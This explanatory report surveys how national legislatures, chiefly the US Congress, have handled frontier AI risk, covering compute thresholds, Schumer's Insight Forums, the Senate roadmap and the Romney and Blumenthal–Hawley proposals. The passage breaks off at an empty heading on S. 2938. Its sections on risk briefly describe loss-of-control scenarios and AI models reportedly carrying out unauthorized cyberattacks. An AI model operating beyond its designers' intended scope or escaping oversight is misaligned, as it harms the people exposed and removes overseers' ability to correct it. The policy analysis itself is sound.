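# How National Legislatures Have Acted on Frontier AI Risk, and Which Measures Lasted

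## How legislatures act on frontier AI risk and how a measure ends

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Since 2023, national legislatures have held hearings on the dangers of these models, convened forums, run consultations and drafted bills. Few of these efforts produced a law. Most leading developers are American, but the US Congress had enacted no safety statute for their models by the start of December 2026. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that lawmakers still had no clear consensus on which ideas a final bill should contain.

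Ten national efforts cover most of the ways a measure on frontier AI risk can end. Six are American, and the other four are from the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and South Korea. Understanding them requires a little technical background and rather more knowledge of legislative procedure.

### The models and the risks

"General-purpose" means that one model can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing images or operating a computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies are at the frontier.

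Frontier bills mostly address help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of human control, while public debate about AI also covers jobs, copyright and bias. The bills tend to set a high threshold for severity. In the FRONTIER Act, a US House bill of July 2026, the threshold is 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

Legislators worry that a model could guide a novice through steps in making a weapon that used to require an expert. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule this out. Nobody knows how much physical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, would still hinder a novice. Nuclear weapons appear more in the legal definitions than in the evidence. Bengio and colleagues cover biological and chemical risks in a dedicated section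 but have no section on nuclear risks.

The evidence on cyberattacks is much stronger. In one competition, an AI agent (a system that acts with little supervision) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Criminal and state-linked groups already use AI in their operations. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates the evidence for cyberattacks and fraud as strong.

Loss of control is harder to identify, partly because people define it so differently. Bengio and colleagues define it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Using evidence from before December 2025, they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for that. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), a US Senate bill from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, uses a much broader definition. Its "loss-of-control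 scenario" includes any system that operates beyond the scope its designers intended. The unauthorized cyberattacks by AI models that AP describes seem to meet the bill's definition, but they would not meet the stricter one if the developers could still shut the systems down.

Politicians and researchers disagree about whether any of this justifies a law. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that in September 2026 House Speaker Mike Johnson called the industry's warnings overstated and President Trump called the issue a "hoax". Bengio and colleagues describe a dilemma for legislatures, which may entrench rules that don't work if they act early but may leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

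### Why bills count computation

Frontier AI keeps advancing, so a statute can't easily regulate "whatever is best this year". Drafters want something they can measure, and most have chosen training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act both set it at 10^26 operations, while the EU's AI Act sets it at 10^25.

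Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip at full speed performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, ten thousand chips would perform about 9.9 × 10^25 operations in a year, just under the American threshold of 10^26. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a 10^26 run would cost roughly $70 million.

Heim and Koessler's case for using training compute as the measure is largely practical. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model. Small firms and universities can't afford enough compute to cross the threshold, so the law doesn't cover them. But the link between compute and danger is loose at every step. More compute tends to lower a model's error in training, lower error tends to mean more capability, and more capability tends to mean more risk. Heim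 and Koessler therefore want the threshold to serve as a first filter. A developer that crosses it would have to notify the government and test the model, and the test results would then largely determine which safeguards are needed.

How much can slip under the filter? DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, makes a good test. The company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives 49 billion active parameters (the adjustable numbers that the model uses for any one piece of text) and 33 trillion tokens, or word fragments, of training data. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter per token:

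6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3.3 × 10^13) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24

That is about a tenth of the 10^26 threshold. Yet DeepSeek estimates from its own benchmark results that the model trails the best models in reasoning by only three to six months. The rule of thumb leaves out later stages of training, but those would have to add more than nine times as much compute to reach the threshold.

Developers also gain capability by using more computation when a model runs, which lets it work through intermediate steps before it answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold regimes and finds that none imposes a duty based on this computation. It gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in one design and perhaps 10^24 in another that makes up the difference at the time of use. Hooker, a researcher quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), calls fixed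 thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". That criticism seems right about a law that relies on the number alone, but it has less force against a filter that officials can adjust.

Nobody can be sure whether to raise or lower the threshold. Better algorithms get the same capability from less compute, which is a reason to lower it. But more and more models cross any fixed threshold, and a regulator who has to watch them all will want a higher one. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) dates the first model above 10^26 FLOP to February 2025 and projects about 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects 45 to 148 by the end of 2028.

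The American bills make it difficult to lower the threshold. Under S. 2938, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. The FRONTIER Act would let an official raise the threshold by rule, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two lead authors. The summary mentions no power to lower it.

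### From a hearing to a fine

A legislature can do a lot about an issue without binding anyone. The weakest instrument is the hearing, where a committee questions witnesses, usually in public. A hearing places no duty on companies, so there is nothing to undo, and a new committee chair can drop the subject by scheduling something else. A forum, where legislators invite executives, researchers and campaigners to talk, has no more legal force than a hearing.

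In a consultation, the government publishes options and asks for written replies. This creates a record and some expectation of a response, but the minister who opened the consultation, or a successor, can shelve the result without a vote.

A framework document sets out what a law should contain, but the legislature can ignore it and its issuer can replace it. The White House issued one on 20 March 2026 that sought a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

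A bill is the legal text of a proposed law. A committee can kill it by doing nothing, and its sponsors can rewrite it at any point, as with the FRONTIER Act. Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte had released a draft by early June 2026 (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and they introduced the bill on 23 July. LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act*, lists it as pending in a House committee. By November, Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

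A bill becomes a statute once the legislature passes it and the head of state signs or assents to it. Campaigners want statutes mainly because repealing one takes another statute. A legislature can more easily weaken a statute by withholding its funding, and in many countries a court can strike it down. Some statutes also set their own end date. S. 2938, for example, would end its testing programme after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

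Statutes usually leave the detail to an agency, which writes implementing rules. The FRONTIER Act would give a new Commerce Department official 180 days to write each of three sets of rules, including one on the minimum contents of the safety framework that a large developer must publish. A later agency head can rewrite such rules by repeating the procedure. In the United States, a court can also annul them, and Congress can overturn them by resolution.

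Enforcement comes last, when a regulator or prosecutor investigates a company and seeks a penalty. The FRONTIER Act would allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for most breaches. Enforcement is the strongest instrument, but it is fragile because officials can stop bringing cases without changing the law.

Executive orders do not follow this sequence. A US president can instruct federal agencies without Congress, and the next president can cancel the instruction just as easily. President Biden's order of October 2023, which set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, ended that way. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that for a year the main federal attempts to override state AI laws also rested on an order, a framework and a proposed agency statement, none of them a statute. Measures that safety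 advocates like have the same weakness. Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some informal testing of models, and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it and firm it up".

### How a bill ends

Each US Congress lasts two years. A bill that has not become law by the end lapses, however far it got, and its sponsor must reintroduce it and start over in committee to continue. The current Congress, the 119th, ends on 3 January 2027. Later bills often reuse the text of lapsed ones. In September 2026, for example, Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were working on a bill that builds on one they had steered through committee in the previous Congress.

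A bill that reaches the Senate floor usually needs the support of 60 of the 100 senators, because the chamber's rules allow debate to continue until three-fifths of senators vote to end it. This means 41 senators can block a bill that a majority supports. Certain budget bills can pass by simple majority. Supporters of a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws put it in such a bill in 2025, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

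The president can veto a bill that both chambers have passed, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. The midterm elections of November 2026 gave Democrats 56 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 House seats, by Lau and colleagues' count. If Democrats all vote together, they will need four Republican senators to close a debate. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need eleven Republican senators and about thirty House Republicans. Trump opposes restrictions on the industry, so the votes needed for an override may matter more. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan bills but calls their scope and timing uncertain under divided government.

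One way around these obstacles is to add a measure to a must-pass bill, such as the defense authorization act, which Congress passes every year with many other measures attached. A president who objects to one of them has to weigh vetoing the whole bill. In late 2026, lawmakers of both parties were trying to add limits on AI chip exports to the defense bill.

Britain, Canada and Australia have parliamentary systems, where the government normally controls the timetable and can pass most bills it cares about. Bills there more often run out of time. Prorogation, which the prime minister requests, ends a session of parliament, and unfinished bills generally lapse unless members agree to carry them over or revive them. All remaining bills lapse when parliament is dissolved before an election. South Korea has a president and a single-chamber National Assembly, whose pending bills lapse when its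 four-year term ends.

A government can also announce a bill and never introduce it, which leaves no text to compare with later versions and no vote that anyone has to answer for.

### Naming the outcomes

Eight terms describe where a measure stands. One measure can earn several of them over its life.

- **Lapsed:** the legislature's term or session closed before the bill passed.
- **Abandoned:** the government or sponsor gave the measure up, openly or by letting it drop, with no deadline forcing the decision.
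- **Revoked:** someone with the power to cancel a measure already in effect did so.
- **Renamed with a new purpose:** the body or programme survives, but under another name and with a different job.
- **Reintroduced:** a sponsor brought a lapsed bill back, in the same or an altered form.
- **Delayed:** the measure still stands, but the authorities have put back the date on which its duties begin.
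- **In force:** its duties apply now.
- **Enforced:** an authority has used the measure against someone who broke it.

A measure is durable if it keeps its legal force, funding and original purpose after political priorities change. Legal force alone is not enough, because a statute can remain law after losing its budget, and ministers can give an agency a different purpose while keeping its staff.

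The ten cases, roughly in order of their starting dates:

| Case | Main instruments | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Canada: Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | Bill | 2022–2025 |
| US: Senate AI forums and roadmap | Forum, framework document | 2023–2024 |
| US: bills to test or license advanced models | Framework document, bills | From 2023; S. 2938 on 29 September 2025 |
| US: AI safety institute and the defense act | Executive action, must-pass bill | From 2023 |
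| UK: bill on the most powerful models | Promise of a bill | From 2024 |
| Australia: mandatory guardrails | Consultation | From 2024 |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | Statute | Passage in 2024, in force from 2026 |
| US: attempts to override state AI laws | Budget bill, executive order, framework document | Senate vote 1 July 2025; order 11 December 2025; framework 20 March 2026 |
| US: FRONTIER Act | Bill | Draft June 2026; introduction 23 July 2026 |
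| US: other bills of 2026 and the midterms | Bills | Election 3 November 2026 |

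## The US Senate's AI forums and roadmap, 2023–2024

The Senate's work on frontier models began with a public hearing. Over the next year, its leaders held a series of private forums and then published a framework document. The hearing, forums and document covered most of the questions that later bills had to address.

### The hearing of May 2023

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a Senate Judiciary subcommittee to regulate companies like his. He suggested that the government require licenses and tests for models "above a threshold of capabilities". Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, introduced S. 2938 together two years later.

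The other witnesses were Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of current AI, and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), records a disagreement between them. Senator Lindsey Graham pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a license, and he wanted an agency that could grant and revoke licenses for AI tools. Altman was enthusiastic, and Marcus agreed that there should be an agency. Montgomery did not want a new agency and said only that some tools might need a license. IBM wanted Congress to regulate risky uses of AI, not the technology itself.

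A license or a compute threshold applies to a model before anyone knows how people will use it, whereas IBM's approach would apply only once someone had put the model to a risky use.

The senators worried more about other harms than about catastrophe. Blumenthal quoted an earlier remark by Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. He then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which Blumenthal called his own biggest nightmare. Altman talked about jobs until Marcus pointed out that Altman still hadn't named his worst fear. Altman then said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that this could happen in many ways.

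### Schumer's case against ordinary hearings

Five weeks later Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, said that hearings like this one would not be enough. In a speech at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, he said that senators at a hearing make opening statements and then take five minutes each to ask about different issues (CSIS, 2023). He said AI would have become something else by the time Congress acted on the results. He also thought that even the experts did not yet know which questions legislators should ask.

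Schumer proposed "AI Insight Forums" at which developers, scientists, union leaders and critics would argue in one room, "doing years of work in a matter of months". He also offered the SAFE Innovation Framework, which put innovation first, as the "North Star", and listed four other aims: security, accountability, protection of democratic foundations, and explainability, meaning that users should be able to learn why a system gave a particular answer.

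He did not guarantee success, however, and said committees would remain the main drivers of AI policy. Axios (2023) likewise reported that committee chairs would still have to propose the legislation.

His complaint about hearings was partly fair, since five-minute turns produce scattered questioning. But Graham needed only one turn to get a clear difference between IBM and OpenAI on the public record, under oath. Most of the delay in American lawmaking comes later, when a committee has to vote and the sponsors have to find 60 senators, and a better format for discussion does not shorten it.

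### Nine closed sessions

Schumer hosted the forums with another Democrat, Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The four called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group and held nine sessions between 13 September and 6 December 2023. The first was a general opening session, and the rest covered, in order, innovation, the workforce, high-impact uses such as lending and health care, elections, privacy and liability, transparency and copyright, long-term risk, and national security. Only the eighth, on long-term risk, dealt mainly with the dangers that frontier bills address. The hosts counted more than 150 experts, and Fortune (2023) counted 165 guests.

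The first session drew the most attention. Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and Sundar Pichai attended, along with union presidents, civil rights leaders and a few researchers. More than 60 senators came, according to Schumer's count, reported in The Washington Times (2023). The hosts kept out the press and the public. Senators could submit written questions but could not question the guests directly, according to The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation*.

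The argument for privacy was that people speak more freely without cameras. After the first session, Schumer was pleased that participants had "talked to each other unvarnished" (Senate Democrats, *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*). The hosts also hoped that experts who rarely met would challenge each other's claims, which witnesses at a hearing seldom do at length.

Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, objected that the arrangement let billionaires lobby Congress in private. "I'm a U.S. senator and I don't get to ask questions," she told Raw Story. Hawley boycotted the session. He objected in Fortune (September 2023) to the idea of "the biggest monopolists in the world" advising the Senate. That week, he and Blumenthal put forward their own proposal for a licensing agency.

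The balance of guests varied a good deal between forums. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023), a running record of attendees and discussions, shows that 13 of the 127 attendees at the first seven forums came from labor unions. Miller judged the ninth forum, on national security, perhaps the least balanced. Of its 21 guests, two came from civil liberties groups, one came from a union, and most of the others came from technology and defense. Schumer mentioned China or the Chinese eight times in his opening remarks, which ran to about 450 words.

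The hosts thought that holding the forums in private had revealed agreement. Young said before the seventh forum that he had expected more disagreement about the role of government. After the first, Senator Cory Booker told reporters that everybody on the panel believed government had a regulatory role (Michigan Public, 2023). But Altman and Montgomery had both already said this in public in May, while disagreeing about whether there should be an agency at all. Agreeing that government has "a role" is also compatible with nearly any bill, including a very weak one.

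### The forum on doomsday scenarios

The eighth forum took place on the morning of 6 December 2023. The 17 participants included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, prominent AI researchers worried about extreme risk. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and Aleksander Mądry of OpenAI came from the leading developers. Andrew Ng and Martin Casado, who both invest in AI companies, also attended, as did Rocco Casagrande of Gryphon Scientific.

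*Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (Schumer, 2023) set out a plan to spend an hour on risks and an hour on solutions. Schumer asked whether AI could make it easier to create a deadly new pathogen, and whether other countries would follow if the United States slowed work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. He also asked the guests for new metaphors for AI because he had heard enough comparisons to fire and electricity.

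He began by asking each participant to state, in thirty seconds or less, a "p(doom)" and a "p(hope)" for AGI. P(doom) is AI researchers' slang for the probability that AI leads to a catastrophe such as human extinction. Some of those present told Miller that hearing the term in the Senate was surreal.

Malo Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI. He put the probability at a double-digit percentage but didn't think the exact number mattered. He considered a chance of one in two, one in four or one in six unacceptable.

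Russell rejected the question, telling Miller that doom is "not a probability, it's a decision problem", because people are still choosing what to build. A senator who asks for the odds of an AI disaster is one of the people who can change them. This is a good point, but estimates are still useful because a legislature deciding how much to spend on a danger needs some idea of how likely it is under current policy.

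Hodan Omaar, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, also declined to name a number, but for a very different reason. She put the risk from AGI in the same range as other hypothetical and unproven dangers, such as physicists creating a black hole with a particle accelerator. Her comparison works only if the evidence for both is about equally weak, and participants disagreed about whether it was.

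Russell also noticed that several participants said zero, and that these were almost exactly the people with money in AI. This is one participant's account, and the causation could run either way. People who think the risk is negligible are more likely to invest in AI companies, and those who think it is large are more likely to work where Bourgon does.

Participants told Miller that the rest of the discussion was partly about priorities. Okezue Bell, who led the group Fidutam, said many speakers thought that addressing present harms such as discrimination and disinformation would also help prevent long-term ones. Some raised the theory that companies like OpenAI exaggerate the danger so that regulation will keep out competitors, but attendees said others quickly dismissed it. Bourgon argued that any system that can act outside its intended design poses an obvious risk. S. 2938 later used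 much the same idea in its definition of a loss-of-control scenario. Russell complained that many people were denying the risk, though nobody claimed to know how to control such a system.

Besides the four hosts, Miller's tracker lists two senators, Democrats Tammy Baldwin and Alex Padilla, as attending at least part of the session. Five attended at least part of the national security forum later that day. Congressional staff, who do much of the drafting of any bill, filled the room in the morning. Still, the drop from more than 60 senators to two makes it hard to argue that the forums taught the Senate as a whole about catastrophic risk.

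The record of what participants agreed on also changed. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, Schumer (2023) said everyone could agree that "we must create and enforce guardrails" against a race to the bottom, for long-term risks as well as immediate ones. The working group's summary of the session, published five months later, records no agreement on guardrails. According to the summary, participants differed greatly in how worried they were and mostly agreed on more research and collaboration. Schumer may have overstated the participants' agreement in December, or the milder wording may have been what four senators from two parties could sign.

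### What the roadmap asked for

The working group published its roadmap on 15 May 2024, a year after the hearing, under the title *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. It is a framework document of 31 pages, about a third of them lists of attendees and summaries of the forums. Most of its requests go to Senate committees, and the verbs differ a good deal in strength. In the sections on AI risk and national security they fall into four groups:

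| What the senators wanted | Main subjects |
|---|---|
| Companies to act voluntarily | Detailed testing; holding back systems that cannot meet industry standards |
| Committees to consider, explore or investigate | Rules based on a model's capabilities; a center for sharing information about AI risks; open and closed release of models; security features built into chips |
| Committees to write a definition or framework | When to require evaluation before release; what AGI is and how likely and dangerous it would be; when to restrict exports of powerful AI systems; when to classify a system as secret |
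| Committees to write legislation | Research on AI risks; AI for US cyber operations; military hiring; international research institutes; data tools against drug trafficking |

The last row has the strongest wording, but nothing in it would require developers to make their models safer. The requests that might have led to such a requirement are in the middle rows, and under those, committees would first have had to consider a question or develop a framework.

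The third row contains the most ambitious ideas. One was to decide when a model would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should treat it as classified, under rules like those for secret nuclear information. Another was to develop a policy on AGI. The senators noted that people disagree about what AGI is and how to tell when it has arrived. They asked committees to work with experts to define it, estimate its likelihood and the size of the risks, and base a policy on that analysis.

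The senators leaned towards Altman's side in his disagreement with Montgomery. They wanted committees to consider a "risk regime" tied to what a system can do, and mentioned computation, model size and type of use as alternatives that others had proposed. They also wanted committees to explore "proxy metrics" where tests could not yet measure capabilities directly. That leaves room for a compute threshold as a stopgap, which is close to the first filter that Heim and Koessler recommend.

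The roadmap was more definite about money: the senators wanted annual federal spending on AI outside defense to reach at least $32 billion as soon as possible. The figure came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body, which had recommended $8 billion in fiscal year 2024, $16 billion in 2025 and $32 billion from 2026. Everyone at the second forum had supported spending at least that much. The goal was about eleven times the $2.9 billion that the House task force later estimated the government had invested in AI research and development in 2023, though the two figures may not cover the same things.

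Most of the money the roadmap requested was for research, chips and computing. The list also covered the new US AI Safety Institute, and the senators separately backed defense funds for testing models at the nuclear security agency and for assessing chemical and biological threats. These were probably the most practical requests for frontier safety, since an agency with a budget and some cooperation can begin testing before any law compels developers to take part. But the roadmap couldn't appropriate the money, which both chambers would have had to approve every year.

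### The critics and the sponsors' reply

*US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collected responses the day after the roadmap's publication and described civil society groups as "almost uniformly negative". Much of the criticism was about civil rights. Cody Venzke of the ACLU complained that the senators merely acknowledged that "some have concerns" about biased systems. Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center called the document a roadmap for developing AI that said little about regulating it.

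Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who lead the AI Now Institute, made the most serious charge, that the forums had "functioned as a stalling tactic", diverting the momentum for regulation into a private process that industry dominated. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser who had attended the second forum, also objected to the closed meetings and thought compromise had stripped the roadmap of public protections before any bill existed.

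Those who worried about extreme risks responded more favorably. In *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap*, Tegmark (2024), the president of the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the roadmap's recognition of risks from AGI and asked for faster action. His institute had organized the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security liked the roadmap's preference for capabilities over computing power, but wanted Congress to consider clarifying who is liable when a model has dangerous biological abilities. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, praised the roadmap and promised to help carry it out.

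Schumer replied that critics had misunderstood the roadmap's purpose. *The Road to Regulating AI* (Frazier, 2024) reports that he said it was meant to inform the committees, which would write the bills, and that he hoped for bipartisan legislation that could pass before the end of the year.

The reply is consistent with Schumer's speech in June 2023. He said then that committees would do the drafting, so the roadmap's lack of bill text did not break a promise. The reply is a weaker answer to the complaint about time. Schumer had justified the forums by their speed, but the roadmap came almost eleven months after his speech. The committees then had less than eight months, with a general election in the middle, before the Congress ended.

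Still, the evidence doesn't establish that the forums were a stalling tactic. They didn't stop anyone from drafting. Hawley and Blumenthal worked on their licensing plan throughout, and a group around Senator Mitt Romney wrote a framework for extreme risks. Nobody can show that the Senate would have passed a safety law in 2024 without the forums. But the process did use up the majority leader's attention when public concern was new and he controlled the Senate floor.

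### The House task force report

The House published its own AI report on 17 December 2024, 17 days before the 118th Congress ended. The task force that wrote it had twelve members from each party, with the Republican Jay Obernolte as chair and the Democrat Ted Lieu as co-chair. The report has 273 pages, 66 findings and 85 recommendations, according to Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi (2025) in *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI*. They consider it a firmer basis for policy than the Senate roadmap. One of the three works on government policy at Google.

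The task force's report is more detailed but does not cover frontier risk in more depth. Its fifteen sections cover subjects such as agriculture, health care and small business, and none is devoted to catastrophic risk or loss of control. The task force discussed whether developers should be free to publish model weights, the numbers needed to run a model. It noted that criminals and foreign adversaries could exploit published weights, but it did not find restrictions justified and left open the possibility of adding them later.

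The section on preemption, the power of a federal law to displace state laws, turned out to matter most. The task force listed several ways to preempt state laws, including uniform national rules, minimum or maximum standards for the states, and a temporary ban on state action, but it recommended only that Congress commission a study. Within seven months the Senate voted on a version of that ban, and Obernolte's own 2026 draft bill also proposed to override state laws.

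### Where the requests went

Congress did not pass the legislation Schumer hoped for in 2024. Negotiations over a package of AI bills collapsed in December, and any bill named in the roadmap that had not passed by 3 January 2025 lapsed. None of the senators' ideas about testing developers' models has become a federal requirement. Several of the same questions came up in later bills, but the drafters may not have taken them from the roadmap, since some had been under discussion since the hearing.

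The senators had asked for a test of when a developer must have a model evaluated before release. The roadmap favored a test based on capabilities but would have allowed one based on compute in the interim. Hawley and Blumenthal had also heard Altman propose a capability threshold, but their bill, S. 2938, uses a compute threshold, as does the FRONTIER Act. Compute has become the usual measure, probably in part because nobody yet has a capability test reliable enough to decide whom a law covers.

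Legislators have found it easier to work around the request to define AGI. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophe by its toll and S. 2938 defines loss of control by a system's behavior, so neither requires a regulator to decide whether a model is AGI. This is an advantage in a statute, because a company could contest a definition that experts dispute. But the senators also wanted an estimate of how likely AGI is and how dangerous it would be, which would still be useful to Congress because its members disagree about whether the danger is real.

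Export controls have had the most persistent support. The roadmap called for ensuring that the Commerce Department actively managed its existing chip controls and for investigating whether it needed new powers. The chip limits proposed for the defense bill in late 2026 addressed the same subject and did not depend on a separate AI law passing.

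## US bills to test or license advanced models

While the Senate's leaders held their forums, two smaller groups of senators considered whether the government should be able to stop the release of a dangerous model. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a licensing system in September 2023 and introduced S. 2938, a bill on mandatory testing, two years later. Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, led a second bipartisan group, which proposed licenses in April 2024 and introduced S. 5616 that December. Both groups had dropped licensing by the time they introduced their bills.

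### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Hawley and Blumenthal announced their framework on 8 September 2023, five days before the first of Schumer's forums. The text published by Sen. Blumenthal's office would require companies that develop "sophisticated" general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, to get a license from a new independent body. Companies whose models are used for high-risk purposes, such as facial recognition, would also need a license. The framework combined the two approaches that Altman and IBM had argued for at the May hearing.

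License holders would have to run programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing data and reporting harmful incidents. The new body could audit applicants, and its staff would work under strict conflict-of-interest rules. The framework would also let victims sue over harm after release, and AI companies could not rely on Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post.

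The text set no safety standard for a license, no deadline for a decision and no penalty for releasing a model without one. Those details largely determine how restrictive a licensing law is. At a hearing four days after the announcement, where Microsoft's president Brad Smith was a witness, Blumenthal said the only question about regulation was "how soon and what", according to his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*. He hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). S. 2938 came 21 months after that date.

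### The Romney group's framework

In April 2024, Romney, the Democrat Jack Reed, the Republican Jerry Moran and the independent Angus King sent their framework to the senators drafting the Senate roadmap, which came out a month later. Reed's office, in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, called the proposal the first congressional framework to deal exclusively with extreme risks from advanced AI.

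It was much narrower than the Blumenthal–Hawley plan. The full text, which the policy database AGORA reproduces as *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), covers only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. It applies to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and that are either general-purpose or intended for work in one of those fields. The government would step in at three points:

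- **Hardware:** companies that sell or rent out large amounts of computing would vet their customers and report big purchases.
- **Training:** developers would notify an overseer before they started training a covered model.
- **Release:** developers would need a license, which could limit who got the model. A low-risk model might qualify for open release, and a riskier one only for vetted customers.

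The tiered license was a good idea, because it gave officials something between full approval and a ban.

The senators left open whether the overseer would be the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency, or a coordinating body modelled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign takeovers for security risks. They invited comments until 17 May, the day the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sent its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024). MIRI praised the framework but wanted it to cover loss of control as well as misuse, since a system that people cannot control could cause a catastrophe even when its users mean well.

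### How S. 5616 would have worked

On 19 December 2024, the four senators and the Democrat Maggie Hassan introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616). The bill settles on the Commerce Department, which would set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office under an official whom the Senate had to confirm. It keeps the framework's definition of a covered model and adds that the model must be accessible to users in the United States. A model would then go through these steps:

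1. The office designs a test of whether a model increases chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. It has a year from enactment to do so.
2. The developer runs the test itself, then sends the office the results and written notice that it wants to release the model.
3. The head of the office may open a review and demand more material. A review must end within 90 days.
4. If the review finds that the developer has not reduced the risks to national security enough, the head of the office may prohibit the release and must explain why.
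5. The developer can ask for another review or appeal to the Commerce Secretary, and either one can take a further 90 days.

The office could fine a company up to $1 million a day for breaking the rules. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years.

S. 5616 measures an increase in risk against what a person could do without access to a covered frontier model. This stops a developer from arguing that its model is only slightly more dangerous than last year's, because the baseline excludes last year's frontier models. But the baseline includes models below the compute threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used roughly a tenth of 10^26 operations by the estimate given earlier, so anything a would-be attacker could learn from it would be part of the baseline. As models like it improved, the test would become easier to pass.

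The sponsors presented the bill as gentle. In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, Sen. Hassan's office called the evaluation a "take-home test" and promised a "presumption of approval". The bill doesn't contain the second phrase, but it has a similar effect because a developer can go ahead if it hears nothing from the reviewing office.

The bill may be less strict than its sponsors intended. It forbids releasing a model that the office has prohibited, but it does not expressly forbid releasing one during the review. The Commerce Secretary could probably close this gap through regulations on timing, which the bill allows. The gap would matter most for open models, since nobody can recall downloaded weights. Developers worried that a slow office could make the wait longer than 90 days, because the count starts only when the office accepts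 a developer's notice.

The bill omits the framework's tiered licenses and the notice before training. It also bars the office from requiring tests for any other kind of risk, so MIRI did not get its tests for loss of control. For new and unforeseen risks, the office would only conduct studies and report to Congress every two years.

The hardware rules survived and would require cloud providers and sellers of advanced chips to check who their foreign customers were. Owners would also have to report any data center capable of 10^20 operations per second. At full theoretical speed, a data center of that size would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs are slower, but the rule would still apply to most data centers that could train a covered model in a month or two.

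S. 5616 would have authorized $50 million for the office and let it hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules. The Center for AI Policy, in *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks*, called it the first federal bill to provide for robust oversight of frontier systems. Romney introduced the bill 15 days before that Congress ended and he retired, so it had no chance of passing. He said he hoped it would be a "starting point for discussion" for Congress and the incoming Trump administration.

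### What S. 2938 requires

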